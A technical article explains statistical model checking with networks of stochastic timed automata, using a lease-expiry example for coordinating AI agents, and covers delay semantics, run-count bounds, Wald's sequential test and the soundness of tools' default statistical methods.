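# Statistical model checking of stochastic timed automata for AI agent coordination, and its limits when agents are learned

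## What does it mean to verify a coordination protocol?

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a system will break a rule. An engineer describes the system in a formal model, a computer simulates the model many times, and the share of runs that break the rule is the estimate, given with a stated error. When a system has several components that act at the same time and wait for one another, the model is often a network of stochastic timed automata. These are state machines that have clocks and draw their delays and choices from probability distributions.

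Statistical model checking developed around systems with fully specified behaviour, such as schedulers and communication protocols. The same questions about locks, messages and timeouts now arise for groups of AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions. Today an agent is usually a trained neural network or a language model with access to tools. Nobody has specified how such a program will behave, so it is much harder to judge how well a result about the model applies to the actual agents.

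### What agents coordinate, and how it fails

Several commercial products already run agents in parallel. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on preventing such agents from interfering with each other, mentions Claude Code, which offers teams of sub-agents, and Kimi Agent Swarm, which coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job. Agents that share a job need a coordination protocol, a set of rules about who may send which message, who may hold which resource, how long to wait for an answer, and how one agent hands work to the next. A typical protocol includes locks. A lock is an exclusive right to a resource that an agent takes before changing the resource and gives back afterwards.

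The best-known failure is deadlock, in which every agent is waiting for something that another agent holds. The standard illustration is the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left forks at once and hold on to them, none of them can eat.

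Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, put five language models in this position. With five philosophers moving simultaneously and unable to talk, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. A program that picked legal moves at random deadlocked in 13%. Gemini's rate then fell to zero in 20 episodes when the agents could exchange three rounds of messages before each move, and also when the prompt told them which fork to pick up first. The model was the same throughout, so the difference came from the protocol. (Twenty episodes is a small sample. By the paper's own confidence interval, the true rate could still be as high as 16%.)

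In a livelock, by contrast, the agents keep acting but make no progress, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. A protocol can also fail by being too slow. When the philosophers took turns, which removes most of the difficulty, Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of episodes, largely because it chose to wait so often that the 30-step limit ran out.

Shared files create a different problem when two agents change the same thing. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a file of helper functions and starts writing code that calls one of them, while a second agent renames that function. Each agent has done its own task correctly, but the program no longer runs. Database engineers call this a stale read. In a related problem, the lost update, two agents start from the same version of a file, and whichever saves last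 silently erases the other's work. *S-Bus* (2026) defines a lost update as a case where both agents read the same version, both prepare a change, and both commit against that version, with no fresh read after the first commit.

These hazards are decades old, but language models make them worse. Yang and colleagues point out that a model may reason for seconds or minutes before it acts, while the action takes milliseconds. While the model reasons, other agents can change whatever it has read. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *CoAgent* cites an audit of over 200 recorded multi-agent runs that attributed more than a third of all failures to misalignment between agents. That category includes agents working on the same resource unaware of each other, but it also includes other problems, so the figure covers more than clashes over files.

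Such failures are also not always visible when they occur. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on an experiment that injected faults into the messages between agents over 29,000 executions, and 21% of the failures produced no immediate signal. Anyone counting failures therefore can't rely on error messages, and has to define in advance what a failure is and check every run for it.

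### A lease that runs out

Locks cause problems of their own. Cursor, which develops a coding tool, at first let its agents coordinate through a shared file with locks, and found that agents held locks too long or failed to release them. The usual remedy is to make locks expire. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains that an expiring lock, called a lease, prevents a crashed program from holding a resource forever.

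Suppose a coordinator gives worker A a 30-second lease on a shared file, then passes the file to worker B when the lease expires. A takes between 5 and 35 seconds to read the file, work out an edit and save it. Usually A finishes in time. Occasionally it does not notice that its lease has expired and makes a late write, saving its edit to a file that now belongs to B. If B has already read the file, B is working from an outdated version, and A's edit may be lost when B saves. Neither worker crashes or waits for the other, so neither a deadlock detector nor an error log would show anything wrong.

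The same thing happens to ordinary software. A program can pause at any moment, for instance while it clears unused memory, and a pause longer than the lease causes a late write. Kleppmann notes that the database HBase once had this bug. He explains that checking the lease just before writing doesn't fix it, because the pause can fall between the check and the write. etcd, a service that provides such locks, comes with a small demonstration that reproduces the problem. The trigger is fairly rare in ordinary programs because such pauses are normally short, but it is not unusual for a language model to spend half a minute thinking.

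### Searching every behaviour

Model checking is one way to find out whether a protocol permits late writes. It needs a model, which lists the states the system can be in and the steps between them, and a property, which is a precise statement that every run should satisfy. For the lease, a state records what the coordinator and the two workers are doing and what the clocks show. The property is that no worker writes after its lease has expired. The model checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible step from each state it reaches. If it finds a violation, it prints the run that led there. If it runs out of new states first, it has shown that the model contains no violation.

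In the example, the search would quickly find a run in which A's edit takes 31 seconds. If the engineer changed the model so that edits never take more than 25 seconds, the search would find nothing, which would amount to a proof. It would cover every order of events and every combination of delays the model allows, including ones no tester would have thought of.

The number of states limits exhaustive checking. Each component multiplies the possible combinations, so ten agents with ten states each have up to ten billion joint states. Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues measured this growth, known as state explosion, in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (2004), using a randomized version of the dining philosophers problem. Three philosophers gave 770 states, ten about four billion, and twenty-five about 10<sup>24</sup>. On a desktop computer with 512 megabytes of memory, PRISM, an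 exhaustive tool for probabilistic models, took 41 minutes to check twenty-five philosophers and ran out of memory at thirty. A modern machine would get further, but towards the end of that range each extra philosopher multiplies the number of states by about nine, so better hardware alone does not help much.

### Sampling instead

Sampling avoids the explosion because it never builds the whole set of states. The computer draws random delays and choices, follows a single run to its end, records whether the run satisfied the property, and starts again. Hérault and colleagues used sampling to check a hundred philosophers in about two hours and twenty minutes on the same computer, with only one run in memory at a time. For three philosophers, the exhaustive tool took 0.4 seconds and sampling took 35. When an exhaustive search is feasible, there is little reason to use sampling instead.

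Sampling cannot provide certainty. A failure that occurs once in a billion runs will almost certainly not turn up in ten thousand. Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, state that their procedure cannot guarantee a correct answer, but its user sets limits in advance on the probability of rejecting a true property and on the probability of accepting a false one. Tighter limits require more runs. Bulychev, David and colleagues (2012), in *UPPAAL-SMC*, call statistical model checking a trade-off between testing and formal verification. The method closely resembles the Monte Carlo simulation that industry has long used, but it uses a formal model, so users can ask precise questions about complicated behaviour, such as whether a system can reach some state a given number of times within a given period.

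The methods behind statistical model checking of timed automata developed over about twenty years. Earlier automata models recorded the order of events but not the time between them. Alur and Dill's theory, first presented in 1990 and set out in *A theory of timed automata* (1994), added clocks, so that a model could express a rule like "the channel delivers every message within 3 to 5 time units". Because a clock can show infinitely many values, they also had to prove that a computer can group these values into finitely many cases and search them all. In 2002 Younes and Simmons applied statistical testing to systems with random timing, and in 2004 Hérault and colleagues gave a sampling method for Markov chains, models in which fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state determine the next one. *Stochastic Semantics and Statistical Model Checking for Networks of Priced Timed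 Automata* (David, Larsen and colleagues, 2011) then combined clocks with sampling. In its networks, each component draws a random delay, and the one with the shortest delay acts first.

Sampling can also estimate how likely an outcome is, which a search for violations cannot. David and colleagues give an example in which two players share one hammer and must each drive in three nails. Both have a best possible time of 59 seconds and a worst of 150, so a worst-case analysis cannot distinguish them, but when the delays are random, one of them wins 59% of the time. Similarly, in the lease example, an exhaustive search shows only that a late write can happen, whether it happens in one run out of six or one in a million. If every editing time between 5 and 35 seconds is equally likely, one run in six has a late write.

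### Written and learned policies

A model that simulates an agent must include the agent's policy, the rule by which the agent picks its next action from what it has seen. The coordinator in the lease example has a written policy, which is to give the file to B once 30 seconds have passed. An engineer can copy that rule into the model and check the copy against the original line by line.

If worker A is a language model, its policy is learned and stored in numerical weights, so an engineer can't read off how long A will think about a given file or whether it will read the file again before saving. The engineer can put rules in A's prompt, but whether A follows them still depends on what it learned. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's experiments, Gemini never deadlocked in the 20 episodes where its prompt contained the rule about which fork to take first, so written instructions can work. But in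 the condition with three rounds of messages, the agents made the move they had announced only 76.2% of the time. An engineer who modelled them as always doing what they announced would have been wrong about nearly a quarter of the announcements, even though the group avoided deadlock in every episode.

Most real systems combine a written coordinator with learned workers. The written parts go into the model as they are. Someone has to supply a substitute for the learned parts, perhaps a range of delays or a table of probabilities, and the result depends on how good that substitute is.

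### Three kinds of claim

People say that they have "verified" a protocol when they mean quite different things.

"A late write never happens in the model" is a claim about every run the model allows, and an exhaustive search or a mathematical proof can establish it. The claim is false in the lease example, because the model allows an edit to take 35 seconds.

Sampling can support a weaker statement, such as "a late write happens in at most a fifth of model runs". This is true when all editing times are equally likely, and an engineer can confirm it to any desired level of confidence short of certainty by running enough simulations.

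The similar claim "A late write happens in at most a fifth of real runs" is about the agents themselves and the files they actually receive. Suppose the engineer took the range of 5 to 35 seconds from a week in which A edited only short files, and that A now works on long ones and typically needs 50 seconds. Most real runs will then end in a late write. The simulations will still put the rate at one in six, and running a million more will only make that wrong estimate more precise.

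A claim about real runs needs a large enough sample, a model that matches the agents, and observations made in conditions like those in which the agents will work. Evidence of that kind is scarce. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for language-model agents. They found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for an agent's whole task, and they name inaccurate formal models as one of the weak points. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the nine main claims they examined.

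## How does a network of stochastic timed automata represent agents and time?

A timed automaton describes the states one component of a system can be in, the steps between them, and the clocks that determine when each step is possible. To model a group of agents, an engineer writes one automaton for each agent and each shared component, and connects the automata by signals. The lease example needs three automata, for worker A, worker B and the coordinator.

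### One component

Worker A's automaton has two situations, called locations: Editing and Done. It also has a clock, x, which starts at zero when A receives the file and rises by one every second. The step from Editing to Done represents saving the file. No edit takes less than five seconds, so the step has the guard x ≥ 5, a condition that must hold for the step to happen. Editing has the invariant x ≤ 35, a condition that must hold while A stays there, so A has to save within 35 seconds. Without the invariant, A could go on editing forever, because a guard permits a step but doesn't force it.

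David and colleagues define a component as a tuple (L, ℓ<sub>0</sub>, X, Σ, E, R, I). L is a finite set of locations, ℓ<sub>0</sub> is the starting location, X is the set of clocks, and Σ is the set of signals. E is the set of edges, or steps, each with a start location, a guard, a signal, a set of clocks that it resets to zero, and an end location. I gives each location its invariant. In this definition, guards put only lower bounds on clocks, and invariants put only upper bounds. A state is a location together with a value for every clock, such as Editing with x = 12.4. The state changes either when time passes and the clocks advance, which can continue only while the invariant holds, or when the component takes an edge, which is instantaneous.

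R sets how fast each clock runs in each location. In an ordinary timed automaton, every clock runs at the same speed. If the speeds can differ, a clock can measure something other than time, such as energy or the money spent on a language model's tokens. That is why the 2011 papers call these models "priced timed automata" and then add a stochastic semantics, a rule that assigns probabilities to their behaviours. The later *Uppaal SMC Tutorial* (David, Larsen and colleagues, 2015), a guide to the tool that grew out of this work, instead calls the components stochastic timed automata.

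### Signals between components

An edge can send a signal, which makes the signal an output of that component, or it can respond to one, which makes it an input. The usual notation is an exclamation mark for sending and a question mark for receiving. All signals are broadcasts. The sender never waits for a receiver, and every component that has a response to the signal makes it at the same instant. The lease then looks like this:

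| Component and location | Can stay while | Sends | Response to signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Editing | x ≤ 35 | saveA! once x ≥ 5, then goes to Done | ignores expire |
| Coordinator, LentToA | y ≤ 30 | expire! once y ≥ 30, then goes to LentToB | ignores saveA |
| Coordinator, LentToB | no limit | nothing | saveA? leads to LateWrite |
| B, Waiting | no limit | nothing | expire? leads to Editing and resets z |
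| B, Editing | z ≤ 35 | saveB! once z ≥ 5, then goes to Done | ignores saveA |

A late write has happened if the coordinator reaches the location LateWrite.

The automata must meet several conditions before an engineer can combine them. One is that every component must accept every input in every state, because otherwise a receiver could block a sender. The engineer therefore has to decide how each component responds to each signal in every state. In the table, A ignores the expiry of its lease while it is editing, which is the only reason late writes are possible. If A dropped its edit on receiving the signal, the model would contain no late writes. Which version is right depends on how the real agent behaves.

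Components may not share clocks, so that none can reset another's clock and each keeps the behaviour its author intended. Each signal may also have only one sender, which is why the table has both saveA and saveB. *Input/Output Stochastic Automata with Urgency* (2018), which defines a related model, also forbids two outputs from synchronising, so that each component controls its own outputs. If two workers had to send a signal jointly, neither could decide alone when to send it.

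Each component must also meet two conditions on its own. In any given state, a signal must lead to only one next location, unless the engineer assigns probabilities to the alternatives. David, Larsen and colleagues add in *Statistical Model Checking for Networks of Priced Timed Automata*, the conference version of the 2011 work, that time must always advance. Otherwise, a component could send infinitely many signals within one second, and the simulation would run forever without reaching the next second.

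Because signals and edges take no time, anything that does take time needs a location of its own. To model a slow network, the engineer adds a component that receives each message and passes it on after a delay. To model the bug that Kleppmann described, in which a program checks its lease, pauses and then writes, the engineer needs a location for the pause. A model that treats the check and the write as a single step cannot reproduce the bug, however many simulations the engineer runs.

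### Delays and the race

These definitions allow A to save at any moment between 5 and 35 seconds but do not specify how likely each moment is. The stochastic semantics adds a probability distribution. For each component in its current state, let d be the shortest delay after which it could send something, and let D be the longest delay that the invariant allows. If D is finite, the delay is uniformly distributed between d and D. If there is no upper limit, the delay follows an exponential distribution with a rate supplied by the engineer. With a rate of ½ per second, for instance, the average wait is two seconds. For the coordinator, d and D are both 30, so its delay is fixed.

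The components then race. The simulator draws a delay for each one independently, and the component with the shortest delay wins. If the winner could send several signals at that moment, the simulator picks one with equal probability, unless the engineer has weighted them. For example, an agent that can either save or ask for more time might have weights of three and one. All the other components respond to the signal, and a new race begins from the resulting state.

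These distributions are defaults. Hartmanns (2015) notes in *On the Analysis of Stochastic Timed Systems* that they have maximum entropy, so they assume as little as possible beyond the known bounds or rate. An engineer who knows more about an agent's delays should put that into the model, because delays with the same bounds can have very different distributions. Suppose A's edit consists of three independent stages (reading, planning and writing), each uniformly distributed between 1⅔ and 11⅔ seconds. The whole edit still takes between 5 and 35 seconds, and 20 on average. But it now exceeds 30 seconds only if all three stages are slow, which lowers the probability of exceeding 30 seconds to 1/48, compared with 1/6 when all total times are equally likely.

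The hammering game of David and colleagues depends on the same effect. Axel beats Alex 59% of the time, although their best and worst times are identical. Axel is quick at first and slows down towards the last nail, while Alex's times are distributed differently over the three nails. Before each nail they race for the hammer, and the slower one has to wait. The players also use energy at different rates, and an additional clock records how much they have used. With a limit of 52 units of energy, Alex is more likely to win.

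The delay rule can also produce unexpected probabilities. Hartmanns describes a component that may stay in a location for up to ten time units and has two exits, one open only during the first unit and the other only during the last. UPPAAL SMC gives the first exit a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.9, even though each is open for one unit. The tool draws a delay from the entire range between 0 and 10, and in eight cases out of ten the delay ends when neither exit is open. The component then stays in the location and draws again, when only the second exit can still open. This cannot happen under the formal definition of 2011, where guards have no upper bounds and an exit that has opened stays open. But the tool accepts guards that close again, so the problem can arise in models of an offer that lapses or a window for renewing a lease.

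### The probability of a sequence of signals

From these rules one can calculate the probability that a network in state s sends the signals a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, …, a<sub>n</sub> in that order. Let c be the component that sends a<sub>1</sub>. There is exactly one, because each signal has one sender. Then, in slightly simplified notation, David and colleagues define

P(s; a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>…a<sub>n</sub>) = ∫<sub>t ≥ 0</sub> μ<sub>c</sub>(t) · [ ∏<sub>j ≠ c</sub> Pr(D<sub>j</sub> > t) ] · γ<sub>c</sub>(a<sub>1</sub>) · P(s′; a<sub>2</sub>…a<sub>n</sub>) dt

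The integral runs over every time t at which the first signal could come. The factor μ<sub>c</sub>(t) is the probability density of c's delay at t. The product is the probability that every other component j has drawn a delay D<sub>j</sub> longer than t, so that c signals first. The factor γ<sub>c</sub>(a<sub>1</sub>) is the probability that c sends a<sub>1</sub> rather than another signal available to it at that moment. The last factor is the probability of the remaining signals from s′, the state of the network after every component has waited t and responded to a<sub>1</sub>. The same formula gives that factor, with one fewer signal each time, until no signals remain and the probability is 1.

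In the lease example, a late write is the sequence expire, saveA. The coordinator sends expire at exactly 30 seconds, so t has only one possible value. B is still waiting and has nothing to send. A must have drawn a delay longer than 30 seconds from a uniform distribution between 5 and 35, which has probability 5/30. The third factor is 1 because the coordinator has no other signal to send, and the last is 1 because A now has at most five seconds left and B needs at least five. The probability of a late write is therefore 1/6. The calculation also shows that A's late save always comes before B's in this model, so if B has already read the file, B saves over A's work without having seen it.

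In another example from the same work, both delays are random. One component sends signal a at a time chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, and another sends signal b at a time chosen uniformly between 0 and 2. A third component listens and reaches its final location only if a comes first. The first delay has density 1, and the second is longer than t with probability 1 − t/2. The probability that the third component reaches its final location is therefore the integral of 1 − t/2 from 0 to 1, which is 0.75.

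Suppose an engineer merges the two senders into one automaton that can send both signals. Until it sends the first, it must obey both invariants, so it has to act by time 1. It draws a single delay between 0 and 1, then picks a or b with equal probability. The listener now reaches its final location with probability 0.50. The probability changes because the merged automaton no longer represents the senders as acting independently. The two networks still allow the same timed behaviour, step by step, so an exhaustive search that ignores probabilities cannot distinguish them. Modelling two agents as a single "team" automaton can therefore change the probability of an outcome without changing what the team can do.

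The choice of distribution also matters in this example. David and colleagues find that the probability of reaching the final location within two time units falls to about 0.41 if the second sender's delay has no upper limit and follows an exponential distribution with a rate of ½.

The product in the formula is correct only if the components' delays are independent given their states. Two workers that call the same overloaded server, for example, tend to be slow at the same time. An engineer can represent this by adding the server as a component that signals when it is busy and moves both workers to slower locations. Without the server component, the model will underestimate how often both workers are late.

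### How the simulator produces a run

Evaluating the integral by hand is practical only for very small networks. Statistical model checking generates runs that follow the same probabilities instead. The algorithm of David and colleagues takes an initial state and a limit on some clock, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a delay for every component, uniform or exponential as its current state requires.
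2. Find the shortest delay.
3. If waiting that long would reach the limit, advance the clocks exactly to the limit and stop.
4. Otherwise advance all clocks by that delay, and let the component that drew it take one of its available edges.
5. Let the other components respond to the signal, record the step, and go back to the first step.

The paper proves that a run generated in this way satisfies a time-bounded property with exactly the probability that the integral defines. A later extension, *Statistical Model Checking for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (David, Larsen and colleagues, 2012), also covers the case in which the winner of the race has no available edge when its delay ends. In that case only time passes, and all components race again. Hartmanns's example with two exits relies on this rule.

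In one possible run of the lease model, the simulator draws a delay of 32.4 seconds for A, while the coordinator's delay is fixed at 30. The coordinator's delay is shorter, so it acts first and sends expire, and B starts to edit. The simulator then discards A's first delay and draws another. A's clock is at 30 and its invariant allows up to 35, so the new delay is between 0 and 5 seconds. If the new delay is 1.8 seconds, A acts before B, whose new delay is at least 5. A saves at 31.8 seconds, and the coordinator moves to LateWrite.

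To count such runs, the engineer writes a query. In UPPAAL SMC, the query `Pr[<=60](<> Coordinator.LateWrite)` estimates the probability that the coordinator reaches LateWrite within 60 seconds. The symbol `<>` means "at some point", and `[]` means "at every point". The probability that something holds throughout is one minus the probability that it fails at some point, so a query using one symbol can be rewritten using the other. The limit can also apply to a quantity such as energy or money, or to the number of steps. For more complicated questions, the tool accepts formulas of the form "this holds until that happens, within d time units". Bulychev and colleagues explain that it turns such a formula into extra automata that run alongside the model and detect violations.

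Every query needs a limit because a simulation has to stop. Runs of finite length cannot settle whether B eventually gets the file, since if B has not received it after an hour, it might still do so later. The engineer has to ask instead whether B gets the file within, say, two minutes. Similarly, the engineer has to test for deadlock by checking for a period without progress that is longer than anyone would accept. For working agents, whether they meet a deadline is often the more useful question.

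### When redrawing delays changes the answer

When the lease expired in the run above, the simulator discarded A's delay of 32.4 seconds and drew a new one. Because of the distribution used here, this does no harm, even though A did not restart its edit.

If a component has already waited s seconds, its total delay should follow the original distribution restricted to delays longer than s. For example, if the original distribution is uniform between 5 and 35 and A has been editing for 30 seconds, the restricted distribution is uniform between 30 and 35, and the simulator draws from it. Redrawing this way leaves the distribution of the total delay unchanged, however many interruptions there are. If the coordinator sent a heartbeat signal every ten seconds, A would draw again at 10 and 20 seconds, and the probability that it was still editing at 30 would be 25/30 × 15/25 × 5/15 = 1/6, the same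 as without the heartbeats. Exponential delays are also unaffected by redrawing, but for a different reason. They are memoryless, which means that the remaining wait has the same distribution however long the component has already waited.

Other distributions do not have this property. If A's editing time follows a normal distribution with a mean of 20 seconds and a standard deviation of 5, the probability that an edit takes more than 30 seconds is about 2.3%. But if the simulator drew a new editing time at every ten-second heartbeat, even though A ignores the heartbeat, A would finish only when a draw was under ten seconds, and it would still be editing at 30 seconds in about 93% of runs.

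The general definition from 2012 allows any delay distribution and lets it depend on the current state, so an engineer could in principle supply the correct restricted distribution for every moment. It is easier to draw the duration r once, when A starts editing, and store it in a variable. The invariant becomes x ≤ r and the guard x ≥ r. The race still takes place after every signal, but A's only possible delay is now the time remaining, r − x. *On Zone-Based Analysis of Duration Probabilistic Automata* (2010) describes races this way from the start, with a random duration for each task and a running clock to compare it with.

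Zaytsev (2025), in *Comparing the Modeling Capabilities of UPPAAL and RealySt for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, tested the countdown version. In one model, an event with an exponential delay raced against one with a normally distributed delay with a mean of 5, with negative draws turned positive. A million runs in UPPAAL gave a probability of 0.4487 for the outcome in question, with a margin of about 0.001. RealySt, which computes the set of successful delays and integrates over it, gave 0.4482. Zaytsev also warns that tools differ in when they draw delays and which ones they keep, so models that look the same on paper can yield different probabilities.

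Another solution is to build the delay out of stages, so that the agent passes through several locations in a row, each with an exponential delay. The distribution of the total time can then have a definite peak, although each stage is memoryless. Redrawing is harmless because the current location records how far the agent has got. Choosing stages or distributions that match a real agent requires data.

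### Other versions, and the limits of exact analysis

The name "stochastic timed automaton" also refers to two other models. *Stochastic Timed Automata* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2014) analyzes one of them, a single automaton with random delays and random choices of edge, to determine whether a property holds with probability 1. For many automata the answer does not depend on the exact distributions, which helps when they are unknown. But a yes-or-no answer is much coarser than a probability. In the lease model, the answer for "there is no late write" is no whether the risk of a late write is 1/6 or 1/48.

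The question is still useful for ruling out coincidences. If no edit took more than 30 seconds, the latest A could save would be the exact moment the lease expires. An exhaustive search would report a possible late write, because the model allows the two events in either order at that moment. But with random delays, such a tie has probability zero, so Bertrand and colleagues' analysis would leave it out.

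Modest, a modelling language that Hartmanns describes, stores durations in variables like r above. It also lets the engineer leave some delays and choices open, without assigning probabilities, so a question about the model can have a lowest and a highest answer. Hartmanns points out that replacing an open delay with a uniform one adds information to the model. The value of 1/6 for the lease depends on such added information, because the bounds of 5 and 35 seconds do not imply that all editing times between them are equally likely.

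Exact analysis of networks of priced timed automata is impossible in general. David and colleagues show that, because the clocks can run at different speeds, these networks are as expressive as linear hybrid automata. Such clocks can store numbers and do arithmetic, which is enough to simulate any computer program. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever reach a given line, so it is also undecidable whether a network will ever reach a given location.

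Restricted models are easier to analyze. All the clocks in the lease example run at the same speed, so Alur and Dill's method can search the model exhaustively. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a computer can also decide whether a safety property (a statement that something bad never happens) holds with probability 1 in any of their automata. For more general properties, they have proofs only for certain classes, such as automata with a single clock, and the general case was still open in 2014.

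Computing a probability is harder than deciding whether it equals 1. Each further signal adds another nested integral, and an exact method must track the distribution of all the clock values after each one. If ten agents exchange a hundred messages, the calculation would need a hundred nested integrals for each possible order of messages. The simulator avoids this by following one run at a time, with one definite value for each clock, and it works the same way whether or not the exact question is decidable.

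## How many runs are needed, and what does the result guarantee?

Each simulated run either contains a late write or doesn't, so estimating the probability of a late write is like estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Let p be the true probability that a run of the model contains a late write. If m out of k runs contain one, the estimate is p̂ = m/k. In the lease model p is 1/6, but when a model is too large to solve by hand, the engineer has only p̂ and needs to know how far it could be from p.

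### Choosing the number of runs in advance

The engineer picks a margin ε and an error probability δ, and wants enough runs that p̂ misses p by ε or more with probability at most δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Okamoto proved a suitable bound in 1959, and Hoeffding soon generalized it. To derive it, let X be 1 for a run with a late write and 0 for a run without one. For any positive number s,

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e<sup>−skε</sup> · (E[e<sup>s(X−p)</sup>])<sup>k</sup> ≤ e<sup>−skε + ks²/8</sup>

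The left-hand inequality follows from Markov's inequality, by which a positive quantity reaches c times its own mean with probability at most 1/c. It also requires independent runs, because only then does the mean of a product equal the product of the means. (Runs of real agents may depend on one another, for instance if they share a server.) The right-hand inequality is a lemma of Hoeffding's, which holds for any quantity whose possible values lie within an interval of length 1. The bound is tightest at s = 4ε, where it equals e<sup>−2kε²</sup>. The same bound holds for estimates that are too low, so the total probability of missing by ε or more is at most 2e<sup>−2kε²</sup>. This is no more than δ if

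k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95% confidence, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69, so a margin of 0.05 takes 738 runs and a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445. Making the margin five times narrower multiplies the number of runs by 25. Raising the confidence adds far fewer runs. At a margin of 0.01, going from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles the number, to 38,005. The formula does not include the size of the model, so a hundred dining philosophers need as many runs as three, although each run takes longer.

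Suppose the engineer simulates the lease 738 times and sees a late write in 123 runs, or a sixth of them. The interval is 16.7% plus or minus 5 percentage points, or 11.7% to 21.7%. That is too wide to support the claim that a late write happens in at most a fifth of model runs. With 18,445 runs and the same share of late writes, the interval would be 15.7% to 17.7%, which would support the claim.

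### An exact interval needs fewer runs

Okamoto's formula requires more runs than necessary because it replaces the true probability of each possible count with an exponential upper bound. Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method uses the true probabilities. Its upper limit is the largest value of p for which 123 or fewer late writes in 738 runs would have a probability of at least 2.5%. Its lower limit is the smallest value of p for which 123 or more would have that probability. Whatever the true p is, each limit excludes it with probability at most 2.5%, so the interval contains it at least 95% of the time.

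For 123 late writes in 738 runs, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 14.0% to 19.6%. This is enough to establish that the probability is below 20%, which would take more runs under Okamoto's formula.

The interval is widest when half of the runs fail, so an engineer who knows nothing about p can plan for that case. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence then takes 9,701 runs, about half of Okamoto's 18,445. The engineer can reduce the number further by working in two steps. A small batch of runs, which uses up part of the error probability δ, gives a rough interval for p. The engineer then plans the main batch for the value in that interval that requires the most runs, instead of for one half.

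### Deciding against a threshold

Sometimes the engineer only needs to make a decision, such as whether late writes are rare enough to accept. With Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, the engineer can do this without fixing the number of runs in advance. David and colleagues built a version of the test into UPPAAL, along with an extension that compares the probabilities of two properties without estimating either.

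Suppose the engineer will accept a late-write probability, p, of at most 20%. No finite number of runs can reliably distinguish 19.99% from 20.01%, so the engineer chooses an indifference region around the threshold, say from 18% to 22%, within which either answer is acceptable. The engineer also sets two error rates, α and β, at 5% each. The probability of accepting the protocol is at most α when p is 22% or more, and the probability of rejecting it is at most β when p is 18% or less.

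The test keeps a running total r, which starts at zero and measures how much better a late-write probability of 18% fits the runs so far than one of 22%. A clean run raises r by ln(0.82/0.78), about 0.050, and a late write lowers it by ln(0.22/0.18), about 0.201, so one late write cancels about four clean runs. The engineer accepts the protocol once r reaches ln((1 − β)/α) = 2.944 and rejects it once r falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) = −2.944. Wald showed that these limits keep the actual error rates close to or below the chosen ones.

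Suppose that after 359 runs there have been 60 late writes and 299 clean runs, and r is 2.913, having not yet reached either limit. The next run is clean, so r rises to 2.963 and the engineer accepts the protocol after 360 runs.

When p is 1/6, this test takes about 350 runs on average. If p were exactly 20%, it would take about 860, because the total wouldn't drift in either direction. A test with the same error rates and a fixed number of runs needs about 1,080 whatever p is. The drawback of using fewer runs is that the engineer learns only which side of the threshold p is on.

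Bulychev, David and colleagues, in *Checking & Distributing Statistical Model Checking*, used the test to check whether a probability was at least 0.5 in a small model where its true value was 0.42. They set an indifference region from 0.49 to 0.51 and error rates of 5%. In about ten repetitions the answer was always no, after 409 runs on average. Stricter settings require far more runs. For a model of trains sharing a bridge, the number of runs for one test rose from 14,000 to 2.39 million as they tightened the error rates and the margin from 0.01 to 0.001.

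Running simulations in parallel on many machines is faster, but it can bias the test. A simulator can stop as soon as it sees a violation, whereas a clean run has to continue to the time limit. In the lease model, a late write ends the run by 35 seconds, while a clean run lasts the full 60 seconds of the query. The earliest results from a group of machines therefore contain too many late writes, and the test may stop before the clean runs finish. In the example with a true probability of 0.42, the chance of a correct answer fell towards zero as Bulychev and colleagues added machines. They fixed this by counting results in rounds, with the same number from every machine, so that a quick result isn't counted until the slower ones in its round have arrived.

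### Tools that stop too soon

Budde and colleagues call a procedure sound if its intervals contain the true value p at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever p is. Averaging 95% over all possible values of p is not enough, because the procedure might do badly at the particular p of the engineer's model.

Intervals based on the central limit theorem fail this requirement. The textbook 95% interval, p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k), treats the estimate as normally distributed, which is a good approximation when k is large and p is near one half but a poor one when failures are rare. In the three-stage version of the lease model, a late write has probability 1/48, so there is a 35% chance that 50 runs will include none. Then p̂ is zero, the interval has zero width, and the engineer would conclude with "95% confidence" that late writes never happen. Refinements such as the Wilson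 interval do much better, but Budde and colleagues class them as unsound too.

Another mistake is to compute an interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. This is unsound even with Clopper-Pearson intervals. For a given number of runs, they are narrower when the estimate is near 0 or 1 than when it is near one half. If chance pushes the estimate too far towards 0 or 1, sampling stops early and the error remains, whereas an error towards one half prolongs sampling and tends to shrink. The final estimates are therefore wrong more often than the stated confidence allows. Wald's test allows a check after every run because its limits account for repeated checking.

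Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of eleven tools. For probabilities, they found the following:

| Tool | Number of runs fixed | Margin fixed |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Okamoto: sound | not offered |
| COSMOS | Clopper-Pearson: sound | stops when a normal interval is narrow: unsound |
| FIG | Wilson: unsound | stops when a Student's t interval is narrow: unsound |
| HYPEG | not offered | stops when a Student's t interval is narrow: unsound |
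| MODES, earlier version | Okamoto: sound | Chen's method: unproven |
| MultiVeStA | not offered | stops when a normal interval is narrow: unsound |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto: sound | Okamoto: sound |
| PRISM | Student's t: unsound | stops when a Student's t interval is narrow: unsound |
| SBIP | normal interval: unsound | Okamoto: sound |
| SMC Storm | not offered | Chen's method: unproven |
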